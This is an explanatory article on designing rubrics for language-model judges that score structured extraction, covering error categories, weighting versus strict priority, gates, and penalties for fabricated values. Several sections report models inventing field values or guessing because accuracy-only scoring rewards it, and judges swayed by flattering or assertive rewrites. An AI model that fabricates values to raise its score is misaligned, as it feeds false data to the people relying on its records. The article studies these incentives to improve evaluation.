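# Rubrics for LLM judges that score structured extraction: priorities, fabrication penalties and tie-breaking

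## Extraction, judges and rubrics

Structured extraction turns a document into a record. Current systems use a large language model to read a contract, an invoice or a laboratory report and fill a fixed set of named fields with the values found there. The set of fields is called the schema and is usually a file in JSON, a plain-text data format. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) includes part of a contract schema from the document-management company Box. The schema's "Effective Date" field has a type, date, and an instruction to give the date on which the contract takes effect. The "Parties" field takes a list of names. A third field takes only "Yes" or "No", depending on whether the contract promises the parties the best terms offered to anyone else.

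Schemas can be far bigger than that. Those collected in *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) range from a dozen fields for sports results to 369 for the financial filings of US companies. Few documents state a value for every field in a schema, so the model can leave a field empty by returning null, the JSON marker for "no value".

### Why string comparison is not enough

A simple way to grade an extraction is to have someone read the document and write down the right values (the reference answer), then have a program check whether the model returned the same strings. This works for contract numbers, but it often rejects correct answers for names and free text. An exact comparison fails to match "ABC Corp" with "ABC Corporation", although they are the same borrower, or "BMI" with "body mass index".

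In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) measured how much the grading method affects extraction scores. They had two inexpensive models extract brand, color, size and material from 200 product descriptions under four prompts, which gave 6,400 values to grade. Exact matching failed 3,172 of them. Fuzzy matching, which tolerates a limited number of differing characters and accepts one string inside another, passed 737 of those failures, or 23.2%. Switching from exact to fuzzy matching raised one model's overall score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching between models changed the score by 0.005.

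Fuzzy matching has the opposite weakness, though. A method loose enough to accept "Corp" will also accept some wrong values. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives the example of an invoice for $1,530.00 dated February 12, 2024, from which a model returned the amount 1530.50 and the date 2024-02-31. That date does not exist, but it differs from the correct one, 2024-02-12, in only two of ten characters. Dwivedi and Soni's formula therefore gives it a similarity of 80, which is exactly their passing mark. The wrong amount scores 86.

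The widely used remedy is a judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, use one to decide whether an extracted value and a reference value mean the same thing, because the same thing can be written in different ways ("USA" and "United States") and similar strings can name different things. Their judge also distinguishes exact matches from values with too much or too little detail. If the reference is "children" and the model returns "children aged 5–18 years", the answer is an error under the strict version of their score but not under the medium version. Somebody therefore still has to decide how much detail is right. Some fields don't need a judge. In *Learning to structure data from user-generated thematic corpora* (2026), fields with an exact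 value are compared exactly, and a language model rates only free text, scoring its similarity to the reference from 0 to 10.

### What the judge sees

Some judges see a reference answer. *From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems with such a judge, at the drug companies Bayer and Roche, which extract details such as anesthesia and fasting from old animal-study reports. The judge receives the extracted value, the expert's value and the field description, but not the study report. At the German central bank, Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, also gave the judge separate equivalence rules for each field, so a bearer bond, for example, counts as a match for a bond.

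A judge of this kind is limited by the quality of its reference. Bayer's experts sometimes filled in values missing from the report using other company records. An extraction model that correctly returned null for such a field would appear to have missed a value.

Other judges see only the source document and the extraction. Box's grader receives the document, the schema and the extracted values, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each field along with any corrections. Box cannot keep its customers' documents for later checking, so it has nothing from which to write a reference. In *Comparison of Unsupervised Metrics for Evaluating Judicial Decision Extraction* (2025), a judge reads a court decision alongside seven extracted passages and scores each passage from 1 to 5. This method needs no expert labor, and on Goh and Mueller's invoice it flagged both the impossible date and the wrong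 amount. But the judge has to repeat the extraction to check it, and can tell that a field was wrongly left empty only by finding the missing value itself. Goh and Mueller also report that a judge asked for one verdict on a whole record tends to overlook mistakes in some fields.

Judges also differ in how many outputs they see at once. A pointwise judge scores one output at a time, while a pairwise judge sees two and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *SCAN* (2025) notes that pairwise judging usually gives more reliable results, but that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of competitors. Ten outputs need ten pointwise scores or 45 pairwise comparisons.

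Pairwise comparison is not always reliable. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, point out that its verdicts can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. In one experiment, they rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, and in 9% when it scored each one separately. These were open-ended chat answers. A date or a company name leaves much less room for style, so the gap may well be smaller for extractions.

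### Right, wrong, invented and missing values

The vocabulary for errors in extraction is older than language models. Chinchor and Sundheim (1993), in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, set out the scoring categories of the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of public tests of extraction systems. Their categories still cover almost everything that can happen to a field:

| The document | The output | Outcome | MUC-5 name |
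|---|---|---|---|
| states a value | returns that value | right value | correct |
| states a value | returns a different value | wrong value | incorrect |
| states a value | leaves the field empty | omission | missing |
| states no value | returns a value | fabricated value | spurious |
| states no value | leaves the field empty | correct null | noncommittal |

MUC-5 had a sixth category, partial, which gave half credit for a near match.

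Many authors call any unsupported value a hallucination. The table instead classifies a value by whether the source states one for that field. An invoice date of February 31 is therefore wrong rather than fabricated, even though the model seems to have made it up, because the invoice does state a date. The distinction matters in practice. Ferguson and colleagues observe that an invented value puts false information into whatever system receives the record, while an omission loses true information.

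Precision and recall summarize the outcomes. Precision, called "correctness" in the rest of the discussion, is the share of returned values that are right. Recall, or "coverage", is the share of values stated in the document that the model returned correctly.

precision = right ÷ (right + wrong + fabricated)

recall = right ÷ (right + wrong + omitted)

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the same average of the two, F1 is higher when they are closer together. A system with 50% on both gets 0.50, while a system with 20% recall and 80% precision gets 0.32.

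A wrong value counts in the denominator of both precision and recall. Chinchor and Sundheim reason that the system has both produced a value it should not have and missed the one it should have found. In the Bayer and Roche evaluation, a wrong value lowers only precision, while Hamotskyi and colleagues let it lower only recall. If a document states ten values and a model returns nine right and one wrong, precision and recall are both 90% under the 1993 formulas. Recall is 100% under the Bayer and Roche rule, and precision is 100% under Hamotskyi and colleagues' rule. Anyone comparing published precision figures needs to know which convention was used for each.

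Correct nulls appear in neither ratio, so a model earns nothing directly for leaving the right fields empty. Chinchor and Sundheim excluded them deliberately because a weak system leaves many fields blank when it finds nothing, and credit for those blanks would inflate its score. When they tried counting correct nulls, the ranking of all 17 systems in the previous year's test changed.

Relevance, the remaining term, has no formula of its own. A value is relevant if it is the information its field is meant to hold. Roche's model once extracted Mauritius as the animsalt supplier from the phrase "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys". Mauritius is in the report, but as the place the monkeys came from. Dates are prone to the same confusion. Bayer's older database had many incorrect dates for the first dose, probably because its source systems had mixed up the start of the experiment with the start of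 exposure to the drug.

### Three extractions of one contract

A constructed example illustrates the conflicts between these measures. A contract schema has ten fields: title, parties, signing date, effective date, expiry date, governing law, price, payment term, renewal notice period and liability cap. The contract states the first eight but contains no renewal notice period or liability cap. The parties signed on March 3, 2026, and the contract takes effect on April 1.

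Three models process the contract. Output A has six right values but leaves the expiry date and the payment term empty. Output B has all eight stated values right but adds a 60-day notice period and a liability cap equal to the price, both with no basis in the contract. Output C fills all eight stated fields and correctly leaves the other two empty, but gives March 3, the signing date, as the effective date.

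| Output | Right | Wrong | Fabricated | Omitted | Correct null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The best choice depends on how the record will be used. A lawyer who checks every field by hand might want B, while a payment system that acts on the record without human review might be safer with A. A rubric is meant to settle such questions in advance.

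### A rubric in four lines

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, define a rubric as a scoring instrument made up of criteria and descriptions of quality levels. The criteria can carry weights, and a negative weight works as a penalty. An analytic rubric scores each criterion separately, while a holistic rubric produces a single overall score. One of the prompts in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for general chat answers, is holistic. It lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness without ranking or weighting them, and the judge returns one number from 0 to 100.

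Two judges can still disagree when they score each criterion separately, but the separate scores show where. *MatrAIx* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude grade the same 1,000 extractions using identical prompts, with separate scores for validity of claims, over-claiming, coverage and other criteria. On average, GPT-5.5 scored validity half a point lower than Claude did and coverage 0.43 points higher.

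Here is a specimen for the contract, also constructed, of the kind a careful person might write in five minutes:

1. Judge correctness first.
2. Then judge relevance, and after that coverage.
3. Deduct for invented values.
4. If two outputs are equal, prefer the fuller one.

Line 1 does not define "first". Correctness could carry the largest weight in a summed score, or it could decide the ranking alone unless two outputs are equally correct. It is also unclear whether a correct null counts as a correct answer. If it does, A and C each gain two correct answers that B lacks.

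Line 2 is hard to apply to C's misplaced date. March 3 is a real date from the contract, so a judge who checks values against the document may pass it on correctness and fail it on relevance. A judge with a reference answer fails it on correctness, because the reference date is April 1. Coverage is also unclear, because the field is filled but the right value is missing. C can therefore lose points under one, two or all three criteria for the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch have the judge assess each criterion in a separate call so that it doesn't confuse one with another. That helps when the criteria are distinct, but when their definitions overlap, as they do here, separate calls may penalize the same mistake several times.

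Line 3 does not specify how many points to deduct, whether B loses them once or for each of its two fabrications, or whether B loses any beyond those already deducted for the fabrications under correctness. A judge might also apply the deduction to C because the contract never gives March 3 as its effective date.

In line 4, "equal" could refer to the total, each criterion separately or, with a pairwise judge, the judge's impression that neither output is better. The ambiguity of "fuller" is more dangerous. If it means more correct values, the line rewards coverage a second time. If it means more filled fields, no output can beat B, which filled all ten by making up two values.

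## How a ranking of priorities becomes a score

There are at least three ways to turn "Judge correctness first", the opening line of the specimen rubric, into a score. On the contract example, each has a different winner. These are the correctness and coverage of the three outputs, using the 1993 formulas, in which a wrong value lowers both:

| Output | Correctness | Coverage | Average of the two |
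|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.875 |
| B | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 0.90 |
| C | 7/8 = 0.875 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 0.875 |

Under a lexicographic rule, the scorer compares outputs on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break a tie. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match. If correctness ranks first and output A has the highest correctness, A wins despite its two omissions.

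A gate is a condition that an output must meet before it earns credit for anything else. If the gate rejects every record with a fabricated value and the scorer ranks the rest by coverage, it rejects B, and C beats A by 0.875 to 0.75.

A weighted sum multiplies each grade by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, B wins with 0.90, and the other two score 0.875 each. A rubric that ranks its criteria without giving numbers may well end up with equal weights, which don't put correctness first. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Criteria Matter* that existing methods commonly weight all criteria equally.

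A larger weight for correctness may or may not change the winner. If correctness has weight w and coverage has the remaining 1 − w, the scores are:

A: 1.00w + 0.75(1 − w) = 0.75 + 0.25w

B: 0.80w + 1.00(1 − w) = 1 − 0.20w

C: 0.875w + 0.875(1 − w) = 0.875

A scores 20 points higher than B on correctness and 25 points lower on coverage, so A wins only if a point of correctness is worth more than 1.25 points of coverage. If correctness has weight w and coverage has weight 1 − w, A wins when 0.45w exceeds 0.25, so when w is above 5/9, or about 0.56. B therefore wins if correctness has 55% of the weight and A wins if it has 60%, although "correctness first" describes both rubrics.

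C can't win under any weighting of these two measures, because the better of A and B always scores at least 0.889. The gate therefore selects an output that no weighting would. The winner also depends on the gate's threshold. With a minimum correctness of 0.80, all three outputs pass and B wins on coverage. A minimum of 0.85 excludes B, and C wins. A minimum of 0.90 leaves only A.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes the general problem with rubrics that define their criteria but not how to resolve conflicts between them. In its example, one response wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting and loses by the same margin under another. Both weightings, and every weighting between them, satisfy the rubric.

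### Weights that reproduce a strict order

A weighted sum can produce the same ranking as a lexicographic rule if the grades come in steps. One step on any criterion has to be worth more than the largest possible difference on all the less important criteria together. (*Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* derives the necessary and sufficient conditions for attributes with discrete levels.) For three criteria graded from 0 to 4, in order of importance, this means:

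w₂ > 4 × w₃

w₁ > 4 × (w₂ + w₃)

If the smallest weight is 1, the smallest whole numbers that work for the others are 5 and 25. These are the place values of a three-digit number in base five, with each grade as a digit. Zhukovin, Chkhikvadze and Alimbarashvili (2010), in *Decision Making*, use the same construction with ten levels and powers of ten, by analogy with decimal notation.

If a judge using a 0-to-4 scale gives one extraction 4 for correctness, 1 for relevance and 1 for coverage, and gives another 3, 4 and 4, the weights determine which wins. With weights of 25, 5 and 1, the first wins by 106 to 99, as it would under a lexicographic rule. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it loses by 2.5 to 3.5. For a higher correctness grade always to outweigh the other criteria on this scale, correctness needs more than four-fifths of the total weight. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to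 m, the leading criterion needs more than m/(m + 1) of the total. This threshold is half for yes-or-no criteria, 91% for grades from 0 to 10, and 99% for grades from 0 to 100.

Yes-or-no criteria are the easiest to put in strict order. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) contrasts a good and a bad rubric for a decision memo. The good one gives 5 points for the right recommendation, 3 for reporting a particular error figure and 1 for the correct filename. Since 5 is more than 3 + 1, a memo with the right recommendation always scores higher than one without it. The bad one gives 5 points each for the filename, the error figure and clear headings, and 1 for the recommendation, so a memo that recommends nothing can score 15 out of 16.

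Rao and Callison-Burch divide the sum by the total of the positive weights, which doesn't change the ranking. They also raise any result below 0 to 0 and lower any result above 1 to 1, so heavily penalized outputs can all score 0 even if their sums differ.

### What strict priority costs

Two outputs can differ very little in percentage correctness. Suppose one extraction of the contract returns seven values, five of them right, and another returns ten, seven of them right. Their correctness is 71.4% and 70.0%, and their coverage is 62.5% and 87.5%. A lexicographic rule that compares correctness before coverage ranks the first extraction higher because of the 1.4-point difference, even though it has two fewer right values. A weighted sum would do the same only if correctness had at least about 95% of the weight.

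The problem is worse for long schemas. If a financial filing states a value for all 369 fields of ExtractBench's largest schema, a record with 200 right values and 169 empty fields still has perfect correctness. Under strict priority, it ranks above a record with 368 right values and one wrong one.

In *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) argue that strict priority is unreasonable mainly when options differ only marginally. They see no problem with it when options differ substantially on every attribute that matters, as with two Samsung phones, one of which costs $120 more and has twice the storage. By the same reasoning, strict priority suits a criterion like "names the right parties" better than it suits a percentage.

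Later criteria also rarely affect the result when earlier ones are finely graded, because they only break ties. If grades from 0 to 4 were evenly spread and independent, two outputs would tie on correctness in 20% of comparisons, and on both correctness and relevance in 4%. Coverage, the third criterion, would matter only in that 4%. With grades from 0 to 100, it would matter in about 0.01%. Real grades cluster, so ties are more common than this, but the third criterion may still have almost no influence.

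Grading errors on the first criterion also have a large effect. With weights of 25, 5 and 1, a mistake of one level on correctness moves the score by 25 points, while relevance and coverage together can move it by at most 24. Suppose two records both deserve a 3 for correctness, but one earns 4 on both relevance and coverage and the other earns 0 on both. If the judge mistakenly gives the weaker record a 4 for correctness, that record scores 100 and the better one scores 99. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the better record would still score higher after the same mistake, by 3.5 to 2.

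### Ignoring small differences

One repair is to treat small differences on the first criterion as ties. Tversky analyzed this rule in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) as the "lexicographic semiorder". The first criterion decides if two options differ on it by more than a threshold, and otherwise the second one does. He gives the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that IQ scores are unreliable and so ignores gaps of up to three points. Tversky thought the rule was especially appealing when the first criterion is noisy, as a judge's grades often are.

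The defect of this rule is that its preferences can run in a circle. The contract example shows this with a threshold of 0.15:

- A and B differ by 0.20 in correctness, so correctness decides and A wins.
- B and C differ by 0.075, so coverage decides and B wins.
- C and A differ by 0.125, so coverage decides again and C wins.

The same cycle appears with any threshold of at least 0.125 but below 0.20. Tversky points out that, with such a cycle, the winner of a series of paired comparisons depends on the order of the pairs. Here, the output left out of the first comparison always wins.

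Tversky also tested whether people choose this way. In one experiment, he asked students to choose between pairs of college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. His instructions were much like a "correctness first" rubric. He told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most, but that the other factors had some value and the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Of 36 students, 15 made early choices that roughly fitted the threshold rule. Those 15 returned for a second session, with new applicants spaced to suit each student's apparent threshold. About 31% of their choices among three applicants were circular. Tversky's statistical models predicted 20% if the students' preferences were consistent and 30% if they used the threshold rule. None of the students had noticed the circular choices, and a few emphatically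 denied that they could exist.

His other experiment, with gambles that traded slightly better odds against slightly smaller prizes, started a long dispute. He had selected eight of 18 students as likely to make circular choices, and he found statistically significant violations of transitivity in five of them. Iverson and Falmagne later corrected his statistical test and found significant violations in only one student, as Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) recount in *Violations of transitive preference*.

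Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, raise a different objection. They describe a professor who teaches in a different building each day and always chooses the meeting place nearest to her classroom. Over many weeks, she may choose the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time, even though her ranking is consistent on any given day. They conclude that much of the evidence for circular preferences fits consistent preferences that change over time. Birnbaum (2010) found the predicted circular pattern in very few people across four new studies.

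The latest reanalysis, by Ranyard and colleagues, is more favorable to Tversky. It used his gambling data and four replications to compare two models that allow circular choices. One of these models fitted best for two-thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions. In many cases, though, the better model was one in which people weigh all the differences against each other, without a threshold.

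This dispute is about how people choose, but a program that applies a fixed threshold will produce circles whenever the gaps fall as they do for A, B and C. Sorting grades into fixed bins avoids this, because each output's value then doesn't depend on the output it is compared with. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks model answers this way, placing correct answers before incorrect ones. Among the correct answers, those in a shorter length bin come first, and within a bin the order comes from a reward model, which scores answers by their predicted quality. Bins have a smaller defect at their edges. With bins 0.10 wide, correctness scores of 0.899 and 0.901 count as different, while 0.801 and 0.899 count as equal.

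### Trade-offs, gates and caps

Weighted sums let a user make trade-offs. The lawyer who checks every field by hand may accept one more wrong value in exchange for five more right ones, and a suitable weight expresses that. Sums also can't produce circular rankings, since each output has its own score. Tversky proved a stronger result about judges that compare two outputs criterion by criterion, convert each difference into an advantage for one side, and add up the advantages. With three or more criteria, this method is guaranteed to avoid circular rankings only if every advantage is proportional to the difference, which makes the method a weighted sum.

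Sums are also practical for long rubrics. The rubrics in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) have 16 to 77 criteria per task. In the paper's worked example, two criteria with weights of 10 and 5 receive grades of 4 and 2, for 50 points out of 60. A single sum that kept even 16 such criteria in strict order, following the base-five pattern, would need a largest weight about 30 billion times the smallest. A program can avoid such numbers by comparing the criteria one at a time, but somebody would still have to rank every criterion.

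The drawback of a sum is that points for minor criteria can outweigh a serious error. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Several systems therefore check the essential criteria before adding up points. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer scores zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional knowledge work, gives zero if any mandatory criterion fails. Otherwise the score is 0.40, plus up to 0.35 for "good-to-have" criteria and up to 0.25 for "ideal" ones. The paper argues that a contract review that misses the liability clause leaves the client exposed, however well formatted it is.

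A gate also differs from a deduction, even a large one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that a response can make up for a deduction by adding more material that earns credit. Its rubrics therefore group criteria into dimensions and end each dimension with a failure clause, which states when the whole dimension earns nothing. A response can still make up for a failed dimension with points from the others.

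A gate discards information. A 369-field record with one fabricated value scores zero, the same as a record with a hundred, and if every output fails, the scores can't rank them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, has an intermediate option. Failing a gate gives a score of zero, but failing a "blocker" only caps the score, for example at 0.60. If fabrication were a blocker in the contract example and correctness and coverage had equal weights, B would fall from 0.90 to 0.60. A and C would stay at 0.875, so the rubric would still need a tie-breaking rule.

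### What the arithmetic leaves open

The people who will use the records can narrow down the trade-off by choosing between examples, though no calculation shows which trade-off is right. If they prefer A to B, a weighted sum must give correctness more than 5/9 of the weight. If they prefer C to both, the rubric needs a gate or another criterion.

It is also uncertain how much the choice of formula matters in practice. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) combined the same judge verdicts on the same criteria in different ways and found no consistent improvement.

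When the judge only assigns grades and a program combines them, as in the *ExpertCrowd-SWE* formula, the priorities apply exactly as written. When the priorities appear only in the prompt, the judge has to apply them itself, and arithmetic can't show whether it will. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested six open-weight judges with their reasoning mode off. They handled every control case, in which one response dominated the other or the two were equal. But in 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they picked winners that the rubric did not support between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the judge. These judges had applied majority rules that were not in the rubric. In the earlier example, a majority rule would make grades of 3, 4 and 4 beat 4, 1 and 1, even though the winner is worse on correctness.

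## How penalties for fabricated values trade off against coverage

The third line of the specimen rubric, "Deduct for invented values", doesn't specify how much to deduct. The amount determines how confident an extraction model should be before it fills a field. With no deduction, the best strategy is to fill every field, as output B did. A very large deduction makes it best to return null at the slightest doubt, which reduces coverage.

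### The break-even confidence

Suppose a right value earns 1 point, an empty field earns 0, and any value that isn't right, whether wrong or fabricated, loses c points. If a model has a candidate value with probability p of being right, filling the field earns this on average:

p − c(1 − p)

Filling pays when the result is above 0, which is when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. It rises quickly at first and then flattens:

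| Penalty c | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The penalty can be based on how much work errors create. If a clerk needs one minute to fill an empty field by hand and ten minutes to trace and repair a wrong value, then a correct value saves one minute compared with an empty field, and a wrong value adds nine. So c is 9, and the model should leave the field empty unless it is at least 90% sure. The same schema can have different penalties for different fields, since a mistake in the price probably does more harm than one in the title.

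This simple version treats all empty fields alike, but an empty field can be a correct null or an omission. Let q be the probability that the document states no value. If a correct null earns b points and an omission loses d, an empty field earns qb − (1 − q)d on average. Filling then pays when

p − c(1 − p) > qb − (1 − q)d

A value can be right only if the document states one, so p can't be higher than 1 − q.

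Suppose a model finds a 60-day period in a contract and assigns a 50% probability to it being the renewal notice period, 40% to the contract having no renewal notice period, and 10% to the contract having a different one. With c = 1, filling the field earns 0 on average. If empty fields also earn 0, the choice makes no difference. If correct nulls earn 0.5, an empty field earns 0.2 on average, so the model should leave it empty. If omissions lose 0.5 and correct nulls earn 0, an empty field earns −0.3 on average, so the model should fill it.

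Some benchmarks give credit for correct nulls, including the *ExtractBench* of Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), which shares only its name with the benchmark by Ferguson and colleagues. This credit alone doesn't stop models from guessing. Plain accuracy over all fields gives 1 point for a right value or a correct null and 0 for anything else, so c and d are 0, b is 1, and the condition for guessing becomes p > q. If a model has a 20% chance of being right and there is a 10% chance that the document states nothing, the model scores higher on average by filling the field, even though it will be wrong four times out of five.

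### Stating the penalty in advance

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) base a proposal on the break-even calculation. They argue that language models keep inventing facts partly because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a mistake or "I don't know". With no penalty for mistakes, a guess can only raise the score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

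Their remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. This is the break-even formula solved for c. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 67%.)

A later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses the corrected figure and also gives a version of the rule that rewards abstaining. Instead of losing 3 points for a mistake, a model can earn 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. The incentive is the same because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, never changes which choice has the higher average. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) uses a third scale. At a target of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15,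 a mistake loses 0.85 and an abstention earns 0.

Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a precaution: each model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the instructions included the equivalent of a penalty of 1, the same precaution raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a precaution that they would adopt if they scored with the penalty.

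Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. On the same questions, without any stated rule, o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time, while GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time and wrong 20.8% of the time. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

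The incentive works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* points out that the scoring rule does nothing to ensure this. The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But without the precaution, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

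Smaller models may not abstain more often when the threshold rises. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

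Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, then had them choose between giving the answer and abstaining. They only had to compare the probability with a threshold, but they averaged 0.037 on a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0.

Extraction prompts usually allow null already. If adding a sentence about penalties makes a model return more nulls, the model may be reacting to the wording rather than to the size of the penalty. Varying the stated penalty and checking whether the number of nulls changes with it would help distinguish the two.

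A program can also apply the threshold outside the model by deleting every value whose confidence score is below the break-even. Coverage then can't rise as the threshold rises. But the confidence scores have to be accurate for the material being processed. When Moon adjusted the scores on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than the simple "I abstain" line. A pipeline tuned on invoices could have the same problem with contracts.

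Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real requests, and that a scale of correct, incorrect and abstain ignores how serious an error is. The first limit is less of a problem for extraction, since whoever writes the schema can state the penalties once. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that one fixed penalty sets only one balance between accuracy and coverage. The lawyer who checks every field and the payment system that checks none need different balances.

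An evaluation can also penalize wrong answers without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be correct. It doesn't tell the providers about this penalty, because it aims to measure how often their products abstain by default.

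The judge's own errors can also weaken the penalty. Kalai and colleagues note that judges sometimes pass incorrect answers. Suppose a judge accepts every right value but also accepts 20% of wrong ones, which then earn 1 point instead of losing c. With a nominal penalty of 3, a wrong value loses only 2.2 points on average, and the break-even confidence falls from 75% to 69%. With a nominal penalty of 1, it falls from 50% to 37.5%.

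### A penalty that changes a ranking

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no documents or search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The score is

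100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions count only in the denominator. In the original results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about half of all questions, so its score was around −10. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36, which Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation of the measure.

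Scores have risen a great deal since then. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, came out in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, and calls the result the Net Score. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its Net Score of 46 put it behind Gemini 4 Carbon, with 54. The published figures imply these approximate shares:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at c = 0 | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 3 |
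|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Claude leads by 9 points on accuracy alone, but Gemini leads at any penalty above roughly 0.5. For someone who needs 75% confidence, Gemini should lead by more than 40 points.

Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index treats the same results differently. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index and the "non-hallucination rate" another 5%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. If Claude Fable 5.1 gave right answers to another 1% of the questions instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise to 69%. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69% (22 out of 32) to 71% (22 out of 31), because the same number of wrong answers would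 be divided by a smaller total. If the index simply adds the weighted percentages, the model would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.11 for hallucination, so the extra right answers wouldn't raise its score.

### The penalty hidden in F1

F1, the usual score for extraction, has no visible penalty, but it has a break-even confidence all the same. If R is the number of right values, N the number the document states and M the number the model returned, then

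F1 = 2R ÷ (N + M)

Returning one more value adds 1 to M and, with probability p, adds 1 to R. The average score rises if

2(R + p) ÷ (N + M + 1) > 2R ÷ (N + M)

Multiplying out leaves p(N + M) > R, which is the same as

p > F1 ÷ 2

Output A has an F1 of 0.857, so adding another value raises its expected F1 if that value has more than a 43% chance of being right. Suppose the model's value for the payment term has a 45% chance of being right. If it is right, F1 rises to 0.933, and if it is wrong, F1 falls to 0.80. The expected F1 is 0.86, slightly higher than the 0.857 from leaving the field empty.

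F1 can't be higher than 1, so the break-even is never above 50%, and it is lower for weaker systems. At an F1 of 0.40, a value with a 21% chance of being right improves the average score, as it would with a penalty of only 0.25. Tuning a weak extraction system to maximize F1 therefore tends to make it guess more.

The general version, F-beta, gives coverage more or less importance than correctness. With β = 2, coverage counts as twice as important, and with β = 0.5, half as important. The same algebra gives

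p > F-beta ÷ (1 + β²)

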